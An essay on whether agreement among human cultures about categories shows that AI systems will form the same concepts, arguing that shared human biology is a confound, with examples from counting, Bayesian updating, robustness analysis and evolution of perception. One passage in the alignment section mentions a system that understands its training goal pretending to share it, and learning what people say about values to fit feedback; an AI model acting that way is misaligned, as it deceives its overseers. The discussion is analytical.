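# Shared human biology as a confound in predicting the concepts of artificial minds

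## Why is human agreement used as evidence about other minds?

People in very different societies sort plants, animals, objects and colours in broadly similar ways. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers treat this agreement as evidence that the categories come from the world itself, so artificial minds should find them too. But people also have nearly the same senses, bodies, needs and evolutionary history, so they may agree because they are the same kind of learner.

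Counting is a simple case. In *Numeral Bases*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Comrie classified 196 languages by the arithmetic base of their number words, the *n* in expressions of the form *xn* + *y*. Mandarin, whose word for 26 is literally "two-ten-six", is one of the 125 languages (64 per cent) with base 10. Another 42 use base 20, though 22 of these switch to base 10 for the hundreds. Only five use any other base. The remaining 24 either count along the parts of the body or have number words that stop at about 20 or sooner.

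Having ten fingers explains the preference for ten better than any property of numbers does. Addition and multiplication work equally well in any base, and Ekari, a language of Indonesian Papua, uses base 60. Comrie, in *Typology of Numeral Systems*, proposes that the lower bases typically come from the body: ten from the fingers, twenty from the fingers and toes, and eight, in some languages of California, from the spaces between the fingers. In Hixkaryana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, the word for five means "half of our hands" and the word for ten means "our hands completely". Contact between peoples also spread base ten. Most of Mesoamerica counted in twenties before the Spanish conquest, after which many of its languages borrowed the Spanish word for 100 and began counting in decimal hundreds, so the 125 decimal languages in the survey did not all develop base ten independently.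 The survey is therefore poor evidence that quantities fall naturally into tens, and it gives us no good reason to expect a mind without hands to count that way.

A *learner* is any system that forms categories from experience, whether a person, an animal or an AI system. *World structure* means the regularities and breaks in the environment that exist regardless of who observes them. *Learner structure* means what the learner itself contributes to its categories, through its senses, body, needs and built-in biases. In an artificial system, it also includes the design of the network and the quantity it is trained to improve. *Convergence* occurs when separately formed learners arrive at the same concepts, or at concepts that translate into one another. A *confound* is a factor that could produce the observed result by itself and so weakens the explanation being tested. For example, fingers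 are a confound when base ten is explained by the nature of number. Shared human biology may also be a confound, because it could produce agreement between people that would otherwise be attributed to world structure.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The inference from people to other minds appears most explicitly in work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that throws away most of the information about a system and still allows reliable predictions about it. A gear is a very complicated object, but someone who wants to know how it will turn its neighbours needs only its angle of rotation. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of 2021 on the idea and the evidence for and against it, divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

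- Abstractability: the physical world abstracts well. The information about a system that matters "far away" from it is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- Human compatibility: these small summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures will come to use the same summaries.

Only the middle claim is about people. The convergence claim covers minds that nobody has met yet. Even flawless evidence from human cultures supports its prediction about artificial minds only if people agree because of the regularities that the abstractability claim describes.

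The post borrows John Maxwell's distinction between a stronger and a weaker version of the hypothesis. The stronger version, the *unique* abstraction hypothesis, is that humans and AI systems should arrive at one definitive set of concepts. The weaker version, the *useful* abstraction hypothesis, is that the environment offers a limited stock of good concepts and different learners draw on different parts of it. Two cultures with different concepts are less of a problem for the useful version than for the unique one, since each culture may have picked from the same stock according to its tools and beliefs.

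The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If artificial learners form human-like concepts unprompted, researchers have a better chance of reading what a system has learned. A system trained on a goal stated in human terms is also less likely to learn a similar goal that leads to different behavior once the system is in use. In the most optimistic case, which alignment researchers call alignment by default, a system trained only to predict would form a compact internal version of human values, and developers could then train a second system to use it. Wentworth himself gave this plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance even if the first step succeeds. The plan could fail because a system able to form a concept of human values could also form a concept of what people *say* about values, which would fit human feedback better. An easily learned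 concept also carries a risk, because a system that understands its training goal well is better able to pretend to share it.

### The argument from language

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and have completely different internal parts, so successful prediction doesn't guarantee shared concepts. They point out that concepts do seem to match in practice, since language works at all and babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. They infer that nearly all the work of narrowing down what a word might refer to must happen before the baby hears it.

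Suppose a child knows 100 objects, and a new word could apply to any subset of them. There are 2^100 such subsets, or about 10^30. Each time an adult shows the child whether the word applies to another object, the number of remaining subsets halves, so five examples still leave 2^95. Yet children do settle on the right meaning, or close to it. Five yes-or-no examples can pick out one meaning from a list of about 32, so the child must start with a very short list of candidates, and the adult's meaning must be on it.

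The speed at which children learn words is good evidence that people share concepts before they share a language, but weaker evidence about where those concepts come from. The environment may offer so few sensible groupings that any competent learner would arrive at the same ones. Or children and adults may consider the same groupings because they have similar brains, for reasons that have more to do with primates than with the world. Children would learn words equally fast in either case. The argument supports predictions about other minds only if the shared environment accounts for most of the match, and conversation between humans can't test this because the speakers all share the same biology.

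Besides human agreement, Wentworth and Lorell cite signs that neural networks share concepts with people and with one another, and they prove a theorem about when one learner can guarantee that its concepts translate into another's. Human agreement is still important to their case because it is their only evidence from learners that formed their concepts without help from AI developers or training on human data.

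### The objection from shared biology

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis both accept that people are very similar learners. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* places two human cultures extremely close together in "mind design space", the range of all possible minds, compared with the likely distance between a human and an AI. The post first presents this closeness as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would find hard to follow, and if such similar minds can differ, distant minds should differ more. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised the same objection, that cultures disagree even though people have "pretty much identical cognitive architectures".

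In the discussion under the 2021 post, its author also considered human agreement. People from different cultures can argue about liberty, for instance, which suggests that they share enough concepts to do so. But the author conceded that humans are so similar, compared with the range of possible minds, that we would expect this whether or not the concepts were natural. The author added that worldwide influences such as European imperialism have shaped all cultures, which is the same problem as with the Spanish numerals.

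*Beyond Newton* (Kroupin, Davis and Henrich) traces the old belief that human minds are alike, known as psychic unity, to the anthropologist Adolf Bastian and his student Franz Boas. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives a genetic argument for why people are so alike even though each carries a unique combination of genes. A complex psychological mechanism needs many genes to build it, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every child. If the necessary genes differed substantially from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a complete working set. Selection therefore tends to make the functional design the same in everyone. The remaining inherited differences are mostly differences of degree within that design, or by-products of something else, such as the advantage of biochemical variety against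 parasites.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated the argument with numbers in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If an adaptation has six interdependent parts, and each depends on a gene that one person in ten carries, the chance that one person has all six genes is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The genes almost never occur together, so selection hardly favours them. But if five of the genes have already reached 99 per cent of the population, all five are present in about 95 per cent of people, and a sixth gene that depends on them can spread. Complex adaptations have to develop in this way, with each new gene building on others that are already nearly universal. A summary in the *Rerunning the Sequences* series adds that people naively expect all other minds to work like their own, which misleads them when they try to predict non-human intelligences.

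Tooby and Cosmides also illustrate the effect of learner structure with the smell of excrement, which repels people but attracts dung flies. They argue that, apart from a few gross effects such as gravity, the way an environment affects an animal's behaviour depends on the animal's own psychological mechanisms. Even if every human society classed excrement as foul-smelling, a prediction that flies would do the same would be wrong.

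The genetic argument, however, applies only to complex inherited mechanisms, not to skills that people learn from their culture, such as literacy. It also concerns what selection is likely to produce, so it can't establish how much of a given concept is inborn. Kroupin and colleagues accept that some mental features are universal, with low-level vision as their clearest case, but they object that cognitive scientists often assume universality after testing a narrow range of people. Their example is executive function, the abilities people use to hold back impulses and switch between rules. A review found only 26 cross-cultural studies of it since 2006, of which 23 drew on major cities in countries with compulsory schooling and none included a population without access to formal schooling. Such narrow sampling can make human agreement look wider than it is. The confound is therefore well established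 for early vision but harder to measure for the higher abilities that also go into concepts.

The anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than a hundred traits that occur in every culture ever studied, according to the entry *Human universal*. A trait can become universal, or nearly so, in several ways. It may spread by contact, as decimal hundreds spread through Mesoamerica. It may follow from the shape of the body, or from an inherited mechanism of the kind that Tooby and Cosmides describe. Or it may reflect a fact about the environment that people everywhere encounter. Only this last explanation gives much reason to expect the same trait in a learner with no human body, ancestry or teachers, and we cannot tell from universality alone which explanation applies.

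### Convergence without natural categories

One response accepts that learners converge but gives a more modest explanation. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of May 2026, draws an analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes, despite very different ancestors, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks. Similarly, learners should form similar concepts when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and when the number of good solutions is limited. If any of these conditions changes, their concepts may no longer agree.

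On this view, the expected overlap between two minds' concepts depends on how much the minds share. Aliens who had only physics in common with humans would probably develop concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. If they were also roughly human-sized and acted in similar surroundings, they would likely have categories such as liquids, containers, tools and obstacles. They would have concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

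Unlike the natural abstraction hypothesis, the convergent view holds that agreement among similar systems leaves open whether their concepts are features of the world or "features of similarly-pressured learners". This generalises the objection from shared biology and applies to similar neural networks as much as to similar people. For alignment, the worry is that an AI system's concept of goodness could match the human one in ordinary cases but diverge from it under strong optimisation, if the match depended on conditions that no longer held.

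A commenter on the post replied that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner has to make good predictions and has limited time and space to do so. If those two pressures are enough to produce a concept, then "similar pressures" is hardly a restriction, and the convergent and natural versions of the hypothesis predict much the same thing. The commenter also expected learners with different senses to share many concepts, but granted that if convergence required further shared pressures, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting.

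The reply is strong for some concepts. The post describes the pressure to compress information as highly universal, and gives the example of an apple, which has something like 10^25 degrees of freedom in a full physical description but which a learner can often treat as one body with a position and a momentum. This simplification would greatly reduce the work of almost any learner that has to predict where things will go. Arithmetic is similar, since a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 need not learn it again for sheep, coins and photons. Counting in tens has no such general advantage, and people do it mainly because they have ten fingers and learn it from each other. For most human categories, it is harder to tell how much comes from the general pressure to compress and how much from human bodies and culture. A chair is a physical object, but it is also a seat for a body that bends at the hips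 and knees, so the fact that people everywhere recognise chairs does not show how much of the concept a learner that never sits would share.

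## How much can agreement among similar observers prove?

Agreement between people supports the idea that the world supplies a category only if they would have been less likely to agree otherwise. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the strength of that support depends on how likely the agreement would be if the idea were true compared with how likely it would be if the idea were false.

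### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to the idea that the world supplies some category. If it does, separate societies will probably share the category, say with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, the chance that they agree depends on how similar they are as learners. Learners with nothing in common would agree only by coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. For people with the same eyes, hands and needs, the probability might be 0.7. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

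The researcher then finds that the societies agree. The new probability that the world supplies the category is:

- for independent learners, (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95
- for learners with shared biology, (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

The observation is the same in both cases, but it barely changes the researcher's opinion if the learners share their biology. This also holds for people who start with other opinions. A sceptic who began at a probability of 0.2 would move to 0.83 if the learners were independent, but only to 0.25 if they shared their biology.

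This difference affects predictions about AI. Suppose an AI system has no human body, has learned nothing from human text or images, and forms the category with probability 0.95 if the world supplies it and 0.05 if not. Before looking at human evidence, the researcher would give the system a 0.5 chance of forming the category. Agreement among independent learners raises this to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91. Agreement among biologically similar people raises it only to about 0.57.

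Most of the disagreement about human universals is about the figure of 0.7. If it were 0.3, the researcher's probability would rise to 0.76, and if it were 0.95, human agreement would be no evidence. The right figure also varies between categories. It must be high for counting in tens, because we have ten fingers, but it could be much lower for a category like solid objects.

### How many independent observers are there?

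One might reply that there are thousands of human societies, and that so many observers can't all be wrong in the same way. This would be a good reply if their errors were independent. Suppose that each of *n* societies estimates the same quantity, such as the position of a boundary between two categories. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two societies have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

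σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The second term comes from errors peculiar to each society, which cancel out as *n* grows. The first comes from the errors that all the societies share, and averaging does nothing to reduce it. An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent observers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

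| Correlation *r* | 10 societies | 100 societies | 1,000 societies | Upper limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand societies count as about two independent observers, and so would a million. Even at 0.1, a thousand societies count as fewer than ten.

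The correlation *r* is between the observers' errors, not their answers. Two accurate observers will agree because both are right, which is no reason to discount them. Measuring *r* for human categories is very hard because it requires an independent way of knowing where the correct boundaries are. The formula also applies only loosely, since categories aren't usually points on a scale and some pairs of societies are more closely related than others through common descent or contact. But the limit of 1/*r* doesn't depend much on these details. If all the observers share a source of error, adding more observers of the same kind will not remove it.

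### Robustness analysis

Scientists often have to judge results from imperfect methods that might share a fault. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that mathematical models all simplify nature, so a model's prediction may follow from the biology or only from the simplifications. He proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they have in common, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers now call this robustness analysis.

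Levins was careful about what the models shared. One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. A model with two distinct environments and a model with a continuous range of environments both supported it. But both calculated which population would be best adapted and left out genetics, so Levins added a third model with a single gene in two variants, which also supported the claim. He rejected another claim, that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population, even though two different sets of equations implied it. In both sets, a high growth rate also made an oversized population crash faster, an effect biologists had never meant "growth rate" to include. The equations agreed because they shared this feature, much as societies may agree because their members have the same kind of body.

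The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) sets out Wimsatt's reasoning. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and the methods fail independently, the chance that all of them mislead us is *p*^*n*. With three methods that each fail one time in ten, that chance is one in a thousand.

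Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of several bathroom scales from different manufacturers that all show 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the person weighed something else. Harris says this argument assumes there is no systematic error, which is reasonable only because the scales have different makers. Harris also notes that a person's weight causes the scales' readings, whereas no such causal process connects the truth of a conclusion to the models that imply it. People are more like scales in this respect, since real birds and trees affect what they see. But people share a biology, so their agreement could reflect a systematic error, as it could with scales from one manufacturer.

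Orzack and Sober (1993) argued in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that agreement between models doesn't confirm anything by itself. Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) divides their argument into three cases. If scientists know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever all the models imply must be true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the shared result could be false as well. Robustness analysis is meant for situations in which every model is a simplification, so it doesn't work where scientists need it. According to Schupbach, Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins required his models to share a biological assumption, which guarantees that they aren't independent.

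Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, maintained that an inference is more reliable when several models support it jointly. Weisberg reports that Levins also denied offering a substitute for observation, since scientists use observation both to choose the shared assumptions and to test the predictions. Weisberg himself argues that robustness analysis establishes a conditional statement. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is *rb*/*m*, where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *b* the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and *m* the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. This remains true when modellers limit the prey's food supply or the predators' appetite.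 The robust result is that *if* predators and prey control each other's numbers in the way the models share, a general pesticide will favour the prey. To apply this result to a particular lake or field, scientists still have to check that the condition holds there.

Agreement across many societies on a category is good evidence that a learner with a human body, human senses and an ordinary human environment will probably form it. An AI system may not have all three.

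Schupbach responds to the problem of shared assumptions by arguing that methods needn't be independent to be useful. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that the unusual shape of those particular grains caused the movement, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were alike in most respects, and many of the same faults could have spoiled all of them, but each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. After many more such experiments, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the liquid itself caused the movement.

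On this account, a new observation is useful when the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well and a rival would explain a negative one. Surveying more societies can be useful in this way against some rivals. For instance, if people who have never been to school have the same category, schooling can't be its only source. But we would expect the next society to agree with the previous ones whether the category comes from the structure of the world or from shared biology, so another survey can't decide between those two explanations.

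A learner without human biology could help distinguish world structure from shared biology as the source of a category. In the illustration above, human agreement left the probability of world structure at 0.58. If the AI system also formed the category, the probability would rise to about 0.96, and if it didn't, the probability would fall to about 0.07. One suitably different learner would therefore provide more information than a thousand further societies. This is why experiments vary an artificial learner's design, training and sensors, although each variation can rule out only explanations that depend on what was changed. For example, a system with unusual sensors but human teachers might have learned the category from the teachers.

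World structure and shared biology can both be true explanations of why people agree, since human eyes might have evolved to detect real differences between things. Schupbach treats two compatible hypotheses as rivals when accepting one leaves the other with nothing to add to the explanation of the evidence. A critic who attributes the agreement to shared biology therefore needs to show only that shared biology would be enough to produce it, not that the world lacks the category.

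### Carrying a finding to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the conditions under which a causal finding from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. Suppose that researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from the trial and weight it by the number of New Yorkers in that group:

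*P\**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P\**(*z*), summed over *z*.

*x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Suppose that 30 per cent of younger people and 60 per cent of older people recover with the treatment. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, 39 per cent of patients there will recover, compared with 48 per cent in New York if 40 per cent of people there are young.

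The calculation depends on a causal assumption that cannot be derived from the trial data. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the treatment's outcome. If skill levels differ between the cities only because New Yorkers learn language earlier, the researchers should carry the result over unchanged. If skill levels differ because ages differ, they have to adjust the result. The data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why skill levels differ to choose the right procedure.

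Pearl and Bareinboim state such assumptions openly by drawing the causes as a diagram of variables and arrows. They add a marker, *S*, pointing at every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. Researchers who leave *S* off a variable are therefore claiming that its mechanism is the same in both. Some differences don't stop a result from applying to the second population. If New Yorkers are keener to seek treatment, for example, the treatment effect found in the trial still applies to them, because the trial assigned treatment at random. But if *S* points at every variable, the populations may have no mechanism in common, and researchers can't apply any findings from one to the other.

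A simple diagram for human categories would have one arrow from world structure to the category and another from learner structure to the category. *S* points at learner structure because people and machines differ in their senses, bodies and objectives. Learner structure then has the same role as age in the medical trial, and the formula requires the effect of the world on each kind of learner. Human surveys include only one kind, so they are like a trial that enrolled no older patients and gave New York's doctors no estimate for them. If a machine also forms categories by a different process, *S* points at the category itself as well, and researchers would have to study the machine directly because reweighting the human results cannot help.

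We can generalise from people to machines if the differences between them don't affect the category in question. This is plausible for moving objects, but much less so for chairs. Human universals are also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because no experimenter can remove the differences between species and see whether people still name the species.

### Why every learner contributes something

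These differences can matter because categories based on similarity always depend partly on the learner, as Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, published in 1969, shows. The theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three yes-or-no properties (white, long-necked and noisy) allow for eight kinds of bird. Two swans are white and long-necked, but one is noisy and the other is quiet. A duckling is brown, short-necked and quiet. The swans match on two of the three properties, whereas the quiet swan and the duckling match on only one, so the swans seem to belong together.

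But the birds also differ in other properties, such as "white or noisy, but not both", which the quiet swan has and the other two birds lack. The original three properties define eight kinds of bird, and each property built from them applies to some set of those kinds, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible properties. For any two kinds, 64 of these apply to both and 64 apply to neither, so the two kinds match on exactly 128. The two swans are therefore more alike than a swan and the duckling only if some properties, such as colour and neck length, count for more than others.

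Whether a property is simple depends on where the learner starts. "White" may seem simple and "white or noisy, but not both" artificial. But a learner whose senses directly detected noise and the combined property would have to define "white" as "having the combined property or being noisy, but not both", so whiteness would be the artificial property for that learner. Similarity therefore always depends on how properties are weighted, and a learner needs some weighting before it can begin to group things.

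The theorem doesn't settle whether some weightings work better than others in the world, because it counts possible properties, not how often each kind of bird occurs. Suppose half the birds on a lake are white with long necks, the other half are brown with short necks, and noisy and quiet birds are equally common in both groups. A learner that groups the birds by colour can predict neck length every time, while one that groups them by "white or noisy, but not both" will do no better than chance, because half the birds in that group are quiet and white and half are noisy and brown. Colour works better because of how properties cluster on the lake, which is the same for both learners. This kind of structure could lead very different learners to similar weightings.

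The advantage also depends on what the learner is trying to predict. Colour would be useless to a learner on the same lake that only needed to predict which birds were noisy. Evolution set many of the weightings people start with, and it favoured predictions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

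## Did evolution fit human categories to the world or only to human needs?

Human ancestors who grouped things badly presumably left fewer descendants, so selection may have matched human senses and habits of grouping to real divisions between things. If it did, agreement that comes from shared biology would still be evidence of those divisions, and the objection from shared biology would be wrong to treat biology and the structure of the world as rival explanations of that agreement.

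In the earlier illustration, people had a 0.7 chance of sharing a category that the world did not supply. The evolutionary reply implies that this figure should be lower, because people would probably have evolved differently in a world without the category. The opposing view is that human needs would have produced the category anyway.

### Quine on natural kinds

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gave an early version of the reply while asking why induction works. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that some such sense of similarity must be innate, because an animal that found everything equally alike could never form a habit. Natural selection, he argued, explains why this innate sense leads to good predictions, since creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing.

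This argument supports only a rough fit. Khalidi (2013) explains in *Naturalizing Kinds* that Quine thought colour dominates our innate sense of similarity but is "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Scientists therefore replace groupings by colour with better ones, such as groupings by shared molecules in chemistry and by common ancestry in biology. If the innate groupings had closely matched the structure of the world, scientists would have had less to correct.

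The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), doubted that colour was primary even for infants. Children learn colour words late despite their parents' efforts, and many natural objects don't differ sharply in colour. He thought the ability to pick out separate objects was more likely to be inborn. If he was right, the case that evolution fit human categories to the world is stronger for objects than for colours, since picking out separate solid bodies is useful to far more kinds of learner.

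Quine did not always describe similarity as found in nature. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) quotes a note in which he wrote that similarity "is projected on the world from our associations". Hubálek draws the Darwinian lesson that an organism has to cope with its environment but need not copy the environment's structure.

### Shepard's universals

The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (1994) that selection adapts animals to regularities of every scope, from those of a single habitat to those that hold throughout the universe. Mental principles that come from the widest regularities might therefore appear wherever advanced life has evolved.

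One of his examples is an illusion of movement. When an experimenter alternately shows the same shape in two positions, viewers see a single shape moving back and forth. Nothing has moved, so the path they see must come from their own brains. If the two shapes are flat mirror images, no rotation within the plane can turn one into the other, and viewers see the shape flip over through the third dimension. Mirror-image solid objects would need a fourth dimension to do the same. Viewers never report that movement, and typically see one arm of the object swivel instead. Shepard argues that this is because our ancestors lived in three dimensions and gained nothing from picturing a fourth. Any learner that has to track solid objects in ordinary space will deal with the same three dimensions.

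Shepard's account of colour is less general. Natural surfaces differ in five to eight independent ways in how they reflect light, so an eye would need six to nine types of receptor to recover all the differences, but people have only three. Shepard suggested that three are enough to keep a surface looking the same as the light changes, because daylight varies mainly in its overall brightness and in how much light it contains at the red and blue ends of the spectrum. He conjectured that light on other inhabited planets would vary in similar ways, but acknowledged that many animals active by day would gain little from a third type of receptor.

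If Shepard is right, human colour vision reflects a fact about daylight, but it still discards much of the information about surfaces. An instrument with eight colour channels can distinguish two leaves that look identical to every human.

### The law of generalization

Shepard's best-known proposal concerns how learners extend what they know to new cases. A bird that has eaten one poisonous berry has to decide which other berries to avoid. Shepard took data on how pigeons trained on one colour respond to others, and on how similar people judge colours to be. He then used a method called multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli in an abstract space so that the more alike a learner treats two of them, the closer together they are. In both species, the tendency to treat two colours alike fell off with distance in approximately the same way:

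*g*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*k*)

Here *g* is the chance of treating two things alike, *d* is the psychological distance between them, and *k* sets how quickly *g* falls as *d* grows. At a distance of *k*, *g* is 37 per cent; at 2*k* it is 14 per cent, and at 3*k* it is 5 per cent.

Shepard derived this curve from the learner's ignorance of where a category ends. Suppose berries vary along one dimension and the poisonous ones occupy an interval of unknown length *s*. If one berry is in the interval, the chance that a second berry at distance *d* from it is also in the interval is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. The learner has to average this chance over all possible lengths.

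If the bird initially knows only that the average length is *k*, the assumption that adds the least further information makes the probability of a length proportional to e^(−*s*/*k*). Longer intervals are more likely to have included the first berry, so after eating it the bird should give length *s* the probability density (*s*/*k*²)e^(−*s*/*k*). The average is then

∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) (*s*/*k*²) e^(−*s*/*k*) d*s* = e^(−*d*/*k*), integrating from *s* = *d* to infinity.

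Other reasonable assumptions about length give nearly the same curve. The derivation does not depend on any facts about birds or people, although it assumes that categories occupy regions of the learner's psychological space.

Two later derivations assume less. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) replaces distance in a geometric space with the length of the shortest computer program that turns the representation of one item into that of the other, so it also covers items such as faces or sentences, which don't fit naturally on a few scales. *Efficient Coding Explains the Universal Law of Generalization in Human Perception* (Sims, 2018) starts from the fact that a system that can transmit only so much information will make mistakes. If the system keeps its mistakes as minor as possible on average, its chance of confusing two items falls exponentially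 with how serious that confusion would be. Sims concluded that the law should hold for any such system, biological or artificial.

The law is thus a good candidate for something that people and machines share, but it barely constrains which categories they will form. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than either is to green, so hues form a circle in human psychological space. A machine that measured distance by wavelength could obey the same law and put violet and red farthest apart. In Chater and Vitányi's version, the distance depends on how the learner represents the items, and in Sims's version it depends on which mistakes are bad for the learner.

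### Perception as an interface

Wilson and Bingham (2001) objected that Shepard's evolutionary story could just as well favour flexible perception that supports effective action. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further and denies that selection favours accurate perception. In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file inside the computer is not. The icon helps the user work by hiding the circuitry. Similarly, objects in space could be icons that evolution gave to humans. If so, people agree about them because they all have the same interface.

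A small example with invented numbers shows how selection could favour an inaccurate perceiver. Pools in some landscape hold between one and eight units of water, and every size is equally common. The smallest are muddy and the largest attract predators, so medium-sized pools are the best for drinking:

| Units of water | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for drinking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

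Suppose an animal finds two random pools, can drink from only one, and can sort pools into just two classes. If it separates small pools (1 to 4) from large ones (5 to 8), it learns something true about quantity, but both classes have an average value of 2.5, so it does no better than choosing blindly. Another animal separates medium pools (3 to 6), which have an average value of 3.5, from the rest, which average 1.5. At least one of the two pools is medium three times out of four, so this animal gets 0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 3.0 on average. Its descendants would take over, and they would be unable to tell very small pools from very large ones.

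Sims's derivation would also apply to these animals. Confusing a puddle with a lake does them no harm, so the two are close together in their psychological space. The exponential law is therefore no evidence that a learner's categories match the world.

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) generalised the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compared two strategies that receive the same sensory information. The "truth" strategy estimates the single most probable state of the world behind each perception and chooses the option whose estimated state has the best payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the option with the highest expected payoff over all possible states. With *n* possible perceptions, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n*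 − 1). This is 78 per cent for ten perceptions and 98 per cent for 101.

The theorem is less damaging to accurate perception than its name suggests. Suppose that a plant with a certain appearance is nourishing 60 per cent of the time and deadly 40 per cent of the time. An animal using the truth strategy decides that the plant is nourishing and eats it. It loses because it ignores the 40 per cent chance that the plant is deadly. But an animal that wants to know the truth has no reason to ignore that chance, and by remembering it, the animal can calculate the expected payoff and do as well as its rival. The theorem also counts every possible payoff function, including many that jump up and down without any relation to the quantities in the world, whereas a pool with slightly more water usually has nearly the same value.

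Neither point affects the example of the pools, where the payoff changes smoothly and the animal's senses are too coarse both to represent the pools accurately and to guide its drinking well. A better reply has to question the assumption that the animal uses its perception for only one purpose.

### Perception for many needs

Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for animals that respond to a single cue. Most animals combine several pieces of information to judge what is useful, such as the amount of salt in a food and the state of their bodies. Salty food can be good for an animal that lacks salt and bad for one that has plenty. A sense that registered only "good" or "bad" would have to respond differently to the same food as the animal's need for salt changed, whereas a sense that measures the amount of salt is useful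 in both states. An animal with varied needs therefore benefits from representing facts that don't depend on those needs.

The effect appears in the pool example if the animal also fishes and its catch equals the pool's units of water. Separating medium pools from the rest is then useless for fishing, which is half the time, because both classes have an average catch of 4.5. Separating small pools from large ones raises the average catch to 5.5 but doesn't help with drinking. An animal that makes both distinctions sorts the pools into four classes, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and averages 3.0 from drinking and 5.75 from fishing. It distinguishes puddles from lakes, although selection rewarded it only for getting water and fish.

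In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl (2022) found the same tendency in evolutionary simulations. As they added independent goals, the difference between perception tuned to payoff and accurate perception disappeared. The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change, which is plausible for human vision. A stick looks the same whether a person wants firewood or a weapon.

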